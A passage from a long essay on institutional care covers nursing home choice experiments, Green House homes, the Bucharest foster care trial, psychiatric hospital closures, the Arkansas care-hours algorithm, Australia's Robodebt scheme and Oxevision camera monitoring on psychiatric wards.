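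The administrator then called a meeting on each floor, according to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness. On the fourth floor, she stressed that residents were responsible for themselves. They could rearrange their furniture, pick one of two evenings to see a film, and choose a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. Those residents also got a plant and a film, but nurses watered the plant and staff chose the evening.

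Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active and reported greater well-being. The differences between the floors were very large for an intervention that consisted of a short talk and a houseplant. Nurses judged that 93% of the fourth-floor residents had improved overall and that 71% of the second-floor residents had become more debilitated.

The experiment had only one floor in each group. In *Hotels and houseplants*, an article in The Skeptic, Hall points out that one floor may have had more sunshine, fitter residents or kinder staff. Any of these could produce the same pattern, and no statistical test on individual residents can rule them out. The World Database of Happiness also lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%, so the improvements may not hold for the frailest people on either floor.

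The study became famous for its 18-month follow-up, in which Rodin and Langer found that seven of the 47 people in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group. They reported a z-score of 3.14, which measures how far the difference lies from what chance alone would usually produce. Researchers conventionally treat a score above about 1.96 as statistically significant. A year later, Rodin and Langer published a correction that lowered the score to about 1.7 and called for "a more cautious interpretation" of the deaths.

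Green (2014), a psychologist who checked the figures in an email discussion among psychology teachers, put the corrected probability at about 8%. He doubted that the journal would have published such a result. Hall goes further and concludes that choice had no true effect on mortality, but a study this small can't show that either, because its numbers are compatible with both a halving of the death rate and no effect. By Hall's count, more than 900 works have cited the original paper and perhaps three have cited the correction.

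The claim about well-being has slightly better support. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a later experiment with 14 residents in each group. Those who received a similar message and real choices reported greater competence and self-esteem. But they had just heard a talk about their own competence, which may well have led them to say they felt competent.

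### Visits that stopped

Richard Schulz, another psychologist, ran a similar experiment in 1976 with about forty people in a retirement home. He randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, which avoids the problem of the two floors. Undergraduates visited three of the groups for about two months. People in the first group decided how often the student came and how long each visit lasted. Those in the second knew the schedule in advance but could not change it, and those in the third never knew when a student would come. The fourth group had no visits.

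The first two groups became healthier, more active and happier than the others. They did about equally well, so being able to predict the visits seems to have helped as much as being able to control them. The study therefore doesn't prove that control itself is what matters. But with about ten people in each group, Schulz could easily have missed a moderate difference between these two groups.

The visits ended with the study. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later and published the results in 1978. The people who had benefited had declined steeply, while those who had received random visits or none had stayed fairly stable. The groups that had once done best were now rated lower than the others on health and zest for life.

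Schulz and Hanusa thought that residents' beliefs about their own influence might explain the results. Langer and Rodin's residents had been told that they were capable of running their own lives, and the home went on letting them choose. In Schulz's study the benefit came from a student who later left, and the residents may also have missed a friend. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the point, and ten people per group is little evidence for a general rule.

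The risk is still serious enough to plan for. Care reforms often begin as pilots, with a grant that lasts a year or two and an enthusiastic manager who then moves on. Before residents start to rely on a new freedom, someone should agree to fund it beyond the pilot. Homes should still offer residents things they might later lose, since avoiding all such losses would rule out most friendships.

### Green House homes

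The geriatrician Bill Thomas wanted to replace the usual organisation of nursing homes, and the first homes on his Green House model opened in Tupelo, Mississippi, in 2003. Each house has ten to twelve residents with private bedrooms and bathrooms, and an open kitchen where staff cook the meals.

The Green House model changes jobs as much as buildings. In an ordinary nursing home, separate departments cook, clean and do the laundry, while aides wash and dress residents under a nurse's supervision. In a Green House, the aides do all of this and organise their own work as a team. Nurses remain responsible for clinical care but do not manage the aides. This gives the people closest to the residents some of the power that King, Raynes and Tizard found staff had in the best children's units, and that the care workers in Staffordshire lacked.

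The Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supported the first evaluation of the Green House model, reports that resistance from existing staff in Tupelo was "far greater than anticipated", partly because people lost power or were confused about their roles. The roles have remained unsettled. *Developing the Green House Nursing Care Team*, based on observation and interviews at 11 sites, identified four versions of the nurse's job. In one, nurses kept their traditional authority, and in another they came and went like visitors. Aides' skills, stress and way of delivering care varied with the version.

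The first evaluation, *Resident outcomes in small-house nursing homes*, followed the residents of four ten-person Green Houses for two years. It compared them with 40 residents of the nursing home that had sponsored the houses and 40 residents of another home with the same owner. Green House residents reported a better quality of life on several measures, and their clinical care was at least as good, but they had not been randomly assigned to the houses.

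Afendulis, Caudry and colleagues (2016), in *Green House Adoption and Nursing Home Quality*, used a larger sample of 15 nursing homes that had adopted the model and 223 similar ones that had not. They compared the change in each adopting home with the change elsewhere over the same years, so that existing differences in quality would not be counted as effects of the model. Residents of the new houses had fewer hospital readmissions and pressure ulcers, and fewer of them were confined to bed or had catheters. But most adopters had also kept their old building open, and the improvements disappeared when each organisation was measured as a whole.

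Spending followed the same pattern. Grabowski, Afendulis and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Green House Adoption on Medicare Spending and Utilization*, found that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, spent $7,746 less per year on each Green House resident. Spending appeared to rise in the old buildings, and the total for all residents did not detectably change. Perhaps the organisations moved people with better prospects into the houses, or sent their best aides there. Either would make the houses look better and the old buildings look worse. Or the houses may have reduced spending but held too few people to shift the total. The savings will remain uncertain until researchers can compare residents who had an equal chance of moving.

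Any such savings go to Medicare, not to the homes. The Green House Project's *Evaluating The Green House model* puts the houses' running costs at the national median, but the Project promotes the model and has an interest in that figure. The houses also seem to employ more staff. *Analysis of Green House Home Performance Across Domains* (Andersen, DeVries and colleagues, 2025) linked 53 sites with Green Houses to federal data and found 56% more aide time per resident than the national average, after adjusting for residents' needs. On quality measures, 68% of the sites had four or five stars, compared with 49% of other homes. Susan Ryan, a co-author, has led the Green House Project, and the stars are based partly on the antipsychotic measure that some homes learned to manipulate.

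Having more aides might explain much of the benefit. *Teaming up for long-term care*, which draws on a decade of visits to homes in Canada and abroad, argues that staffing levels, the mix of staff and their pay matter at least as much as the size of the home. That seems plausible, but a Green House both adds aides and lets them decide what to do, and no study has separated the effects of these two changes.

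*Nontraditional Small House Nursing Homes Have Fewer COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Zimmerman, Dumond-Stryker and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 organisations, with 219 small houses, to ordinary homes nearby during the first half of 2020. The figures appear in the review *Learning from the covid-19 outbreaks in long-term care facilities*. Nine in ten of the small-house organisations had no more than 0.30 COVID-19 cases per 1,000 resident-days. The equivalent figure was 1.61 for ordinary homes with fewer than 50 beds and 2.10 for larger ones. The small houses also took in far fewer infected people from hospital, which would have protected them whatever their layout.

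Two later comparisons again found fewer infections in Green Houses, but their results on deaths differed. *Comparing COVID-19 Cases and Mortality Rates* (Young, Barnes and colleagues, 2023), which included 19 Green Houses, found a higher death rate than theirs in large ordinary homes but not in small ones. *Assessing the Influence of Nursing Home Size and Care Models on COVID-19* (Young, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference in deaths between Green Houses and ordinary homes of either size. In the 2024 study, small ordinary homes had the highest risk of infection, about 80% above the Green Houses, so having few beds clearly doesn't explain the Green Houses' lower risk by itself. Private rooms and aides who stay with one household are likelier explanations, since both limit the number of people a resident shares air with.

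### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

Unlike these studies, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned people to live somewhere else, though they were children too young to choose for themselves. Romania's communist government had encouraged large families that many parents could not support, and when it fell in 1989, more than 100,000 children were living in state institutions. In the institutions for babies, a few carers on rotating shifts fed, bathed and changed large groups of children on a timetable, an extreme form of batch living.

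In 2000 the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began assessing 136 children, aged about six months to two and a half years, in six Bucharest institutions. They chose 68 at random to be offered a foster family, and the other 68 received the usual care. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the project recruited, paid and supervised the families itself. The researchers also followed 72 local children who had never lived in an institution.

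Nelson and colleagues published the main cognitive results in 2007. At 42 months, children in the foster care group had an average developmental score of 86, compared with 77 for the usual-care group and 103 for the local children. At 54 months, on a different test, the averages were 81, 73 and 109. Foster care therefore closed about a third of the gap at 42 months and less than a quarter at 54 months. Among the fostered children, average scores depended on how old they were when they moved to a family.

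| Age when the child joined a foster family | Average score at 42 months | Average score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 94 | 85 |
| 18–24 months | 89 | 87 |
| 24–30 months | 80 | 78 |
| Over 30 months | 80 | 72 |

Many people read these figures as evidence of a sensitive period that ends at around age two, but steadily accumulating harm would produce much the same pattern, because children who moved late had also spent longer in an institution. The lottery did not determine when a child moved, and each age band held only nine to 22 children. Both explanations favour moving children early, and neither justifies leaving a three-year-old in an institution.

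Attachment improved more than test scores did. At 42 months, 49% of the foster care group had a secure attachment to their carer, seeking comfort from that person when upset and then settling, compared with 18% of the usual-care group and 65% of the local children. At 54 months, 22% of the foster care group had an anxiety or depressive disorder, half the rate in the usual-care group, but foster care did not reduce attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Girls benefited more than boys. When the team pooled two decades of results in 2023, the average effect of foster care across all outcomes was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Children who stayed with their first foster family did best.

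These comparisons probably understate how much family care helps. The researchers analysed children by the group the lottery had put them in, wherever they later lived, and most of the usual-care group had left institutions by the age of eight. But the project's foster parents had better pay and support than most, so ordinary foster care might achieve less.

Critics objected that psychologists had known since the 1940s that institutions harm babies. If so, the researchers had no real uncertainty to resolve, and they watched 68 children suffer a harm they could have predicted. The team replied that many Romanian officials still believed in institutions and that the country's minister for child protection had invited the study. Without the project, none of the 136 children would have had these foster families. The researchers also promised never to keep a child in an institution for the sake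 of the study, so a child in the usual-care group could leave if the authorities found a family.

That defence rebuts the charge that the study made anyone worse off, but it is less convincing as a reason for keeping a comparison group for so long after the first results had favoured foster care. Romania acted on evidence of this kind in 2004, when it passed a law against placing most children under two in institutions. Unlike Schulz, the researchers had arranged before they began for the local authorities to take over support for the foster families when the project's funding ended, so no child had to return to an institution.

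### Friern and Claybury

Most of the institutions that have closed housed adults, many of them for decades. When the health authority for north-east London decided in the 1980s to shut two large psychiatric hospitals, Friern and Claybury, the psychiatrist Julian Leff set up a team to follow the long-stay patients as they left. The team tracked 670 patients without dementia for five years each. Most moved into ordinary houses with staff, and the health authority transferred money to community services for each patient who left.

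Trieman, Leff and Glover reported the five-year results in 1999. Of the 523 patients still alive, 90% were living in the community, and 59% were in the same home they had first moved to. About a third of the 670 had gone back into hospital at least once. Very few had become homeless or committed crimes, and their death rate was similar to that of comparable psychiatric patients.

Their symptoms had hardly changed, but they had more domestic skills, more friends and far fewer rules, and most wanted to stay where they were. Because these people had tried both, their preference helps address the doubt about patients who told Goffman's successors that they preferred the hospital. The combination of nearly unchanged symptoms and fuller lives also fits what Wing found.

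Staff moved the most able patients first, and for the early years the team compared those who had left with similar patients still waiting to leave. At the end, 72 people remained whom staff considered too aggressive or disturbed for an ordinary house. They went to special units with more staff, and after five years about 40% had moved on to standard community homes. Managers could easily have used these 72 as a reason to keep both hospitals open.

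### Closure without services

American states closed hospital beds faster and with less to replace them. The number of people in their public psychiatric hospitals fell from about 559,000 in 1955 to about 72,000 in 1994. In 1963 Congress agreed to fund a network of community mental health centres, but only about half of the planned 1,500 opened, and many of those preferred patients with milder problems.

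Many former patients moved to another institution. Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people begun in 1965, would not pay for most adults in psychiatric hospitals but would pay for nursing homes, so states saved money by transferring people. In New York City, thousands ended up in privately run adult homes, some with more than a hundred beds. In 2009 a federal judge ruled that the state was unlawfully segregating about 4,300 people in such homes, although nearly all of them could have lived in flats with support. An appeals court overturned the ruling on procedural grounds, and the state settled the case in 2013. People with nowhere to live still face pressure to move into institutions. Marill (2026) argues in *Nursing Homes Have Become Last-Resort Housing* that finding the right care for older people facing homelessness should be part of rethinking long-term care.

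Harsher sentencing did far more to fill American prisons than the hospital closures that people often blame. The economists Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll estimated in 2013 that the closures accounted for only 4–7% of the growth in imprisonment between 1980 and 2000, though that is still tens of thousands of people. The closures also don't easily explain the sharp rise in homelessness in the 1980s, because most patients had left hospital well before then. Cheap housing was disappearing as homelessness rose. Many of the mentally ill people now in jails or on the streets were never long-stay patients. They fell ill after the beds had gone and found little in their place. The London study can't rule out the same problem in England, because it followed only people who already had a hospital bed and a plan for leaving it.

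The worst recent closure was in South Africa. In 2015 the province of Gauteng ended its contract with Life Esidimeni, a private company that looked after long-stay psychiatric patients, and said that this would save money and move people into the community. In 2016 officials hurriedly transferred more than a thousand patients, mostly to 27 charities, none of which had a valid licence. Some of the charities lacked food, heating or trained staff. An arbitration hearing in 2018 put the number of deaths at 144. Gauteng's officials had described community care in much the same terms as the planners in London, but they did not provide the staffed houses or the funding that London had.

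### New houses, old routines

Residents notice a reform when it changes what they can do each day, but buildings are easier to change and easier for inspectors to check. In *The Green House Model of Nursing Home Care in Design and Implementation*, Cohen and colleagues examined 12 organisations and found that the houses followed the model most closely on private rooms, open kitchens and staff teams. The houses varied much more in how much residents could choose or decide, and all of them excluded residents from some key decisions. The Center for Health Design (2016), summarising the same study, reports that a quarter of the homes did not give both residents and families access to the kitchen.

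Even so, the houses improved more than the architecture. According to the same summary, about two-thirds gave residents more choice over when to get up, and nearly all held house meetings. *New Evidence on the Green House Model of Nursing Home Care* (2016) also found some evidence that aides were less likely to leave their jobs, which matters to anyone who needs help in the shower and would rather have it from someone they know.

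English services for people with learning disabilities show that moving residents out of institutions can achieve little by itself. Jim Mansell, who long studied the move out of long-stay hospitals, found that people in small community homes did better on average than those in institutions. But the homes varied so widely that the worst resembled the hospitals they had replaced, and residents could spend hours in a pleasant living room with nothing to do. How well a home served its residents depended largely on how staff worked, especially whether they helped residents cook and clean or did it themselves because it was quicker.

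By this test, the reforms in Bucharest and north London changed daily life most. A Romanian toddler who left the institution had the same caregiver every morning, and a former Friern patient could usually go out without asking. Langer and Rodin's residents gained much less, but they did gain a real choice about their own week. The American transfers to nursing homes and adult homes mostly changed where patients lived, and someone else still decided when many of them got up.

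## Arkansas and Robodebt: automated decisions about care and benefits

In Arkansas, a public programme called ARChoices pays for aides to help people at home with tasks such as washing and dressing. It serves about 8,800 people who are disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to give. The state then gave this decision to a scoring algorithm, and nearly half of the recipients lost hours. In the same period, the Australian government used annual tax records to seek repayment from hundreds of thousands of benefit claimants, many of whom owed nothing. In both places, people had to disprove a calculation to keep help or money that was rightly theirs, even though nobody was physically confined.

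### From 280 questions to a weekly total

The Arkansas algorithm is called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. The recipients' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas explain it in *ARChoices*, a set of training slides. The algorithm worked in four steps.

1. A nurse asked more than 280 questions and scored the answers. For tasks such as eating or using the toilet, the scale ran from 0 for independent to 6 for totally dependent.
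2. Software took about 60 of the answers, including diagnoses and treatments, and ran them through a flowchart.
3. The flowchart put the person into one of 23 groups.
4. Everyone in a group got the same number of hours a week.

The flowchart used cut-offs, so two people with almost the same needs could end up in different groups. For some recipients, scoring 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 ("extensive assistance") on a single task meant losing dozens of hours a month. Previously, a nurse who was unsure between the two could have awarded a number of hours in between. Accurate answers could also mislead, as when an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

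The designers of the algorithm had worked out how much care each group needed relative to the others, but the state chose the number of hours. According to Legal Aid, the Department of Human Services admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind that choice. The top group was entitled to 81 hours a week, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for that group. Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours, while the old programmes had allowed up to 48 for older people and 56 for younger adults.

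### Tammy Dobbs's hours

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. A nurse had given her the maximum of 56 hours a week of help from an aide, or eight hours a day. The aide came at eight in the morning to get her out of bed, help her in the bathroom and make breakfast. She came back at lunchtime and again in the evening to make dinner and put Dobbs to bed. For the next eleven hours, Dobbs stayed where the aide had put her.

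In 2016 an assessor typed in the answers and told Dobbs she would get 32 hours of help a week, 43% less than before, although her condition had not improved. That left just over four and a half hours a day for everything, so she began weighing trips to church against a clean house. Legal challenges later restored her hours more than once.

Seven other recipients who sued the state had also lost an average of 43% of their hours. Their lawyers said in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight Against Secretive Medicaid Home* (2017) that their clients had gone without meals and sat in their own waste. Lawyers choose plaintiffs with strong cases, so these seven were probably worse off than most. Across the programme, 47% of those assessed by May 2016 had lost hours, 43% had gained hours and 10% had stayed the same, according to the Northwest Arkansas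 Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). The state did not publish the size of the changes, so we can't tell from these figures whether total care rose or fell. Legal Aid suspected that the most severely disabled people had lost the most. It based this suspicion on about 100 people who had come to it for help, but the lower limits make it plausible.

### The mistake nobody had noticed

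Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that the algorithm cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Her case went to trial in October 2016. There, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the algorithm's inventor, University of Michigan professor Brant Fries, to sort her assessment into a group himself. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation.

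The company that ran the software had installed a version that did not account for diabetes. Fries later reported that this had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, although he considered the choice between versions marginal and did not call it an error. The company did acknowledge a separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy, which gave wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) points out that these problems came to light only because of the lawsuit. The software had been in use for almost ten months by then.

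According to Legal Aid, which represented the plaintiffs, the official in charge of the programme and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. If that is accurate, it would explain why the department missed both faults.

Recipients could appeal, but few won. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a state legislator told a hearing he had seen figures showing that 281 people had appealed over two years and nine had succeeded. Thomas Nichols, a disability rights lawyer, said at the same hearing that recipients could win only by showing that the state had not given proper notice of the cut or that the nurse had recorded an answer wrongly. A patient had lost even after doctors testified that the patient would probably die without more hours. An appeal like this checks whether staff entered the right answers, but not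 how many hours the algorithm assigns for those answers. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* observes that a successful appeal doesn't help anyone else, since the algorithm stays the same.

### What the courts stopped, and what replaced it

The federal judge in Jacobs's case gave her a partial victory. The judgment in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016) required the state to explain its cuts properly. But the state won on what the judge later called "the core of the case", which was whether its standards were clear enough for people to know how it set their hours. The state could therefore keep the algorithm if its letters explained the cuts better.

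The seven recipients sued in a state court, arguing that the department had never properly told the public what it was adopting. The Arkansas Supreme Court, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, upheld a temporary order protecting their hours. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled in their favour and barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it completed the full public process. Neither his ruling nor the federal one determined how much care a disabled person should get.

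Stopping the algorithm hurt new applicants, who got no hours of care while the department and De Liban argued over what should replace it. The department said it could not go back to nurses' judgment. A federal official agreed, writing that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. De Liban replied that nurses had decided hours with federal approval until 2016. By the end of August, 1,869 applicants were waiting, and several people had gone into institutions. Luke Mattingly, who ran a home care agency, thought the original cuts were wrong but told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, in *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*, "If you have zero hours right now, 30 hours still goes a long way." In September a panel of legislators reluctantly approved rules to bring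 the algorithm back.

A new system replaced it in 2019. Assessors estimated how many minutes of help a person needed with each task, and the state capped the yearly cost of each person's care. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals* that the proposed caps ranged from $5,000 to $30,000. Consultants for the nursing home association had helped draft the rules months before home care agencies or recipients saw them, although the department said it made all the policy decisions.

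Minutes per task are much easier to understand than a flowchart with 23 endings, but the new system was harsher in at least one way, finding 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who challenged it. Many lost their care before they could appeal. The local radio station KHOZ reported in *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* that the department ended one woman's care on the day it received her appeal letter. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

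### Were the nurses any fairer?

Arkansas had a reasonable argument for replacing the nurses' judgment. It said the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the new assessment was "much more objective", according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Two nurses could easily give the same person different hours. A persuasive recipient might get more hours than a shy one, and every extra hour for one person used money that could have helped somebody on a waiting list. When the state created ARChoices in 2016, it was able to clear a list of 554 people.

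Recipients answered that the state had produced no evidence of bias. The state could have checked for bias by sending two nurses separately to the same homes and comparing their figures. De Liban told legislators that nobody had complained to Legal Aid about their hours before 2016, but this is weak evidence, because someone with a strict nurse might never learn that a neighbour with similar needs got more. Nurses also still used some judgment under the algorithm, since they scored the answers. De Liban said the same people got very different scores from one assessment to the next although their condition had not changed. Fries said studies suggested this was rare.

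Nurses could notice things the questionnaire left out, such as a son who had to be at work all day, and adjust the hours. They could also explain their reasons. After 2016, according to De Liban, nurses told people that the computer had decided. This explanation was only half true, because officials had chosen the hours, and it made a decision about money look like a medical finding.

Fries defended the algorithm as a research-based way to share out limited help. But he had advised states to phase in cuts and let staff adjust the results, and he said Arkansas had ignored him. His version seems better than either system Arkansas tried. If nurses could override the score but had to record why, a supervisor could check whether some overrode it much more often than others.

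### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid someone over a year or part of one. The scheme compared those totals with the income claimants had reported. If a claimant could not explain a difference, or did not reply, the software divided the total evenly between the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

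Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year, claims benefits, and truthfully reports no income. She then stops claiming and earns A$1,600 a fortnight, or A$20,800 by the end of the year. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| In each of her 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
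|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |

Over 13 fortnights, the averaged figures produce a debt of A$4,550, although she was paid the right amount. Averaging gives the correct answer for someone who earns the same all year, but people who claim unemployment benefit rarely do. The average was a proxy, like the antipsychotic rate in American nursing homes, and it was least reliable for students and casual and seasonal workers.

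When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Ignored advice and a reversed burden of proof

Some claimants really had been overpaid, and a government is entitled to recover public money. Before Robodebt, staff who found a discrepancy could ask the employer for payroll records. This was slow, and staff looked into only about 20,000 cases a year. They sometimes used averaging too, and many people who had been overpaid never heard from them. Under Robodebt, the government at one point sent about 20,000 letters a week. It could do this because it had passed most of the work to the claimants, who had to find payslips that were often several years old, sometimes from businesses that had closed.

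This reversed the burden of proof. Under Australian law, the government has to prove that a debt exists, and a person's failure to disprove it is not evidence that they owe it. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after being pursued for debts.

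Holmes found that officials were repeatedly warned about the law. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The next year's cabinet proposal nevertheless said that no new law was needed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government kept using averaging and did not appeal, though an appeal might have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone. An outside law firm gave similar advice in 2018, and officials left it as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the solicitor-general also advised that it was unlawful. That month it conceded in the Federal Court that it had no proper basis for a debt it had claimed from a woman named Deanna Amato.

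The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the scheme in 2017. Holmes found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legal position. The Ombudsman's report criticised the letters and the website but did not call the scheme unlawful, and ministers then cited it in their defence. Staff in Staffordshire had similarly been reassured by an inspection that missed pindown.

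In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered more about what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. Split equally among the 433,000 people, the A$475 million would be about A$1,100 each.

### Two kinds of impossible proof

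Arkansas was rationing care, while Australia was enforcing benefit rules. Australian claimants knew that a full set of payslips could cancel the debt, but payslips were hard to find, and many people paid because they assumed the government must be right. Arkansas recipients could easily describe their needs and had doctors to confirm them, but hearing officers could not award more hours on that basis. A right of appeal therefore did little for Arkansas recipients, even those with excellent evidence, or for Australians who had thrown away their old payslips.

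The Arkansas case fits the idea of drift toward control better than Robodebt does. The Arkansas programme existed to keep people out of nursing homes, and officials who wanted consistency and lower costs adopted a tool that made it harder to do so, apparently without intending to. Robodebt aimed to recover money from the start, and some officials kept it going after lawyers had told them it was probably illegal. But most of its staff did not know about that advice and asked claimants to pay the debts that appeared on screen.

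## Oxevision: camera monitoring in psychiatric bedrooms

Oxevision uses cameras to monitor patients on psychiatric wards, many of whom cannot legally leave. Few AI systems come closer to operating inside what Goffman called a total institution. The Arkansas and Australian systems, by comparison, made decisions about people who lived at home. Half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS organisations that run these wards, have used Oxevision, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

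Much of the evidence about Oxevision comes from the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023. Its chair, Kate Lampard, can compel hospitals and companies to hand over documents.

### What the camera picks up

Oxehealth, a company that grew out of the University of Oxford, developed Oxevision. The company and the product are now both called LIO. A unit on the bedroom wall contains a camera and an infrared light, so it works in the dark without waking the patient. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the skin, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. The software calculates the pulse rate from these changes and the breathing rate from the rise and fall of the chest. Both signals are faint, so the patient has to be fairly still.

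Larger movements are easier to follow. The software can tell whether someone is in bed, is standing by the door or has gone into the bathroom, where the camera normally can't see. Staff check each room on a tablet or an office screen and get alerts about events such as a long stay in the bathroom. To take a pulse reading, they open a clear view of the bedroom for about 15 seconds.

The camera films for much longer than that. At a hearing in October 2025, the inquiry's barrister asked Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, and she replied, "Possibly, yes."

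The software that measures pulse and breathing has been a registered medical device in Britain and Europe since 2018. Registration gives some reassurance about the readings, but they make a ward safer only if staff respond to them well.

### Thirty-two checks a night

Nurses on psychiatric wards look in on patients at set intervals to make sure they are safe and breathing. A patient on 15-minute checks gets 32 visits in an eight-hour night, any of which may involve an opened door or a torch. Before its first trial of Oxevision, the Oxford Health trust wrote that such checks could "disturb patients' sleep" and damage relationships with staff. It hoped the camera would let patients sleep, give them more privacy and shorten their stays. Some patients might well prefer a camera to a nurse at the door every 15 minutes.

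The Care Quality Commission's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) lists hospitals' other reasons as earlier warning of self-harm and violence, less pressure on staff, better data and lower costs. Some of these can benefit both patients and staff. For example, a nurse who can take a pulse from the corridor does not have to approach a patient who may hit them. Checking patients without entering the room lets them sleep, but it also saves labour, and a hospital short of nurses may come to value it mainly for that reason.

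### Four trusts and their rules on consent

In February 2026 the Lampard Inquiry asked several trusts outside Essex how they used Oxevision. Its *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), a paper for its July hearing, covers four of those trusts.

| Trust | Where it used Oxevision | Consent | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North East London | A seclusion suite in 2021, then bedrooms on many wards | Not required at first, later opt-in for bedrooms | Ended on most wards, but on by default in seclusion rooms and crisis suites |
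| Oxford Health | Six rooms in 2017, then most wards in stages | Opt-in, but clinicians can override a patient who lacks capacity | Due to reach 25 of 26 wards in June |
| East London | Seclusion rooms only, from 2022 | "Not always sought" | In use on 13 wards |
| South London and Maudsley | One seclusion room and a unit for a single patient, 2019–2022 | Not sought | No longer in use |

North East London changed its position the most. Its first procedure required staff to tell patients about the camera but not to get their consent. If a patient objected, the clinical team would turn it off only "if clinically safe to do so". By October 2023, bedroom cameras were off by default, and staff could turn one on only with the patient's consent or for an identified need. In 2025, with the contract up for renewal, managers asked for a review. The reviewers found too little evidence that the system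 achieved its aims, and little evidence that patients' consent had been informed and free from coercion. They recommended ending its use in all bedrooms and phasing it out elsewhere. Six months later, another paper recommended keeping it in seclusion rooms and the suites for people detained in a crisis.

The reviewers' doubts about consent matter because other trusts have adopted opt-in rules as the remedy. A detained patient depends on the staff for leave, visits and eventually discharge, and may agree to a camera in order to look cooperative, particularly on a ward where ordinary liberties are rewards for good behaviour. An opt-in rule is still better than none, since a patient who refuses can cite the rule.

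Oxford Health expanded its use of Oxevision despite early problems. The trust had suspended testing twice, once because of concerns about governance and security, and in its report on the pilot it complained that the supplier needed to be more open. A later analysis found that feedback from staff and patients was generally positive, although the loss of clinical record systems limited what the analysts could measure. Neither trust had strong evidence of how the cameras affected patients when North East London withdrew them from bedrooms and Oxford Health put them almost everywhere. If a bedroom camera is a restrictive practice, the hospital should have to show that it needs one, which makes North East London's decision easier to defend.

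The case for a camera is strongest in a seclusion room, where it can benefit the patient directly and the monitoring should end when the seclusion does. A patient who has just had a sedating injection may stop breathing properly, and it may be dangerous for staff to go in and check. South London and Maudsley used Oxevision for three years to monitor one woman whom staff kept apart from other patients, partly to reduce the risk to themselves. East London argues that asking every secluded patient for consent could delay monitoring and increase their distress. But secluded patients have little chance to contest the monitoring, since at East London they can object but clinicians make the decision.

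### How a safety net replaces a visit

Both trusts and the company seem to have known that Oxevision might replace in-person observation. North East London's procedure called it a "safety net" between the required checks and told staff to carry on with those checks. East London used the same phrase and acknowledged an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation". The company's materials also emphasise that the system should add to care from staff.

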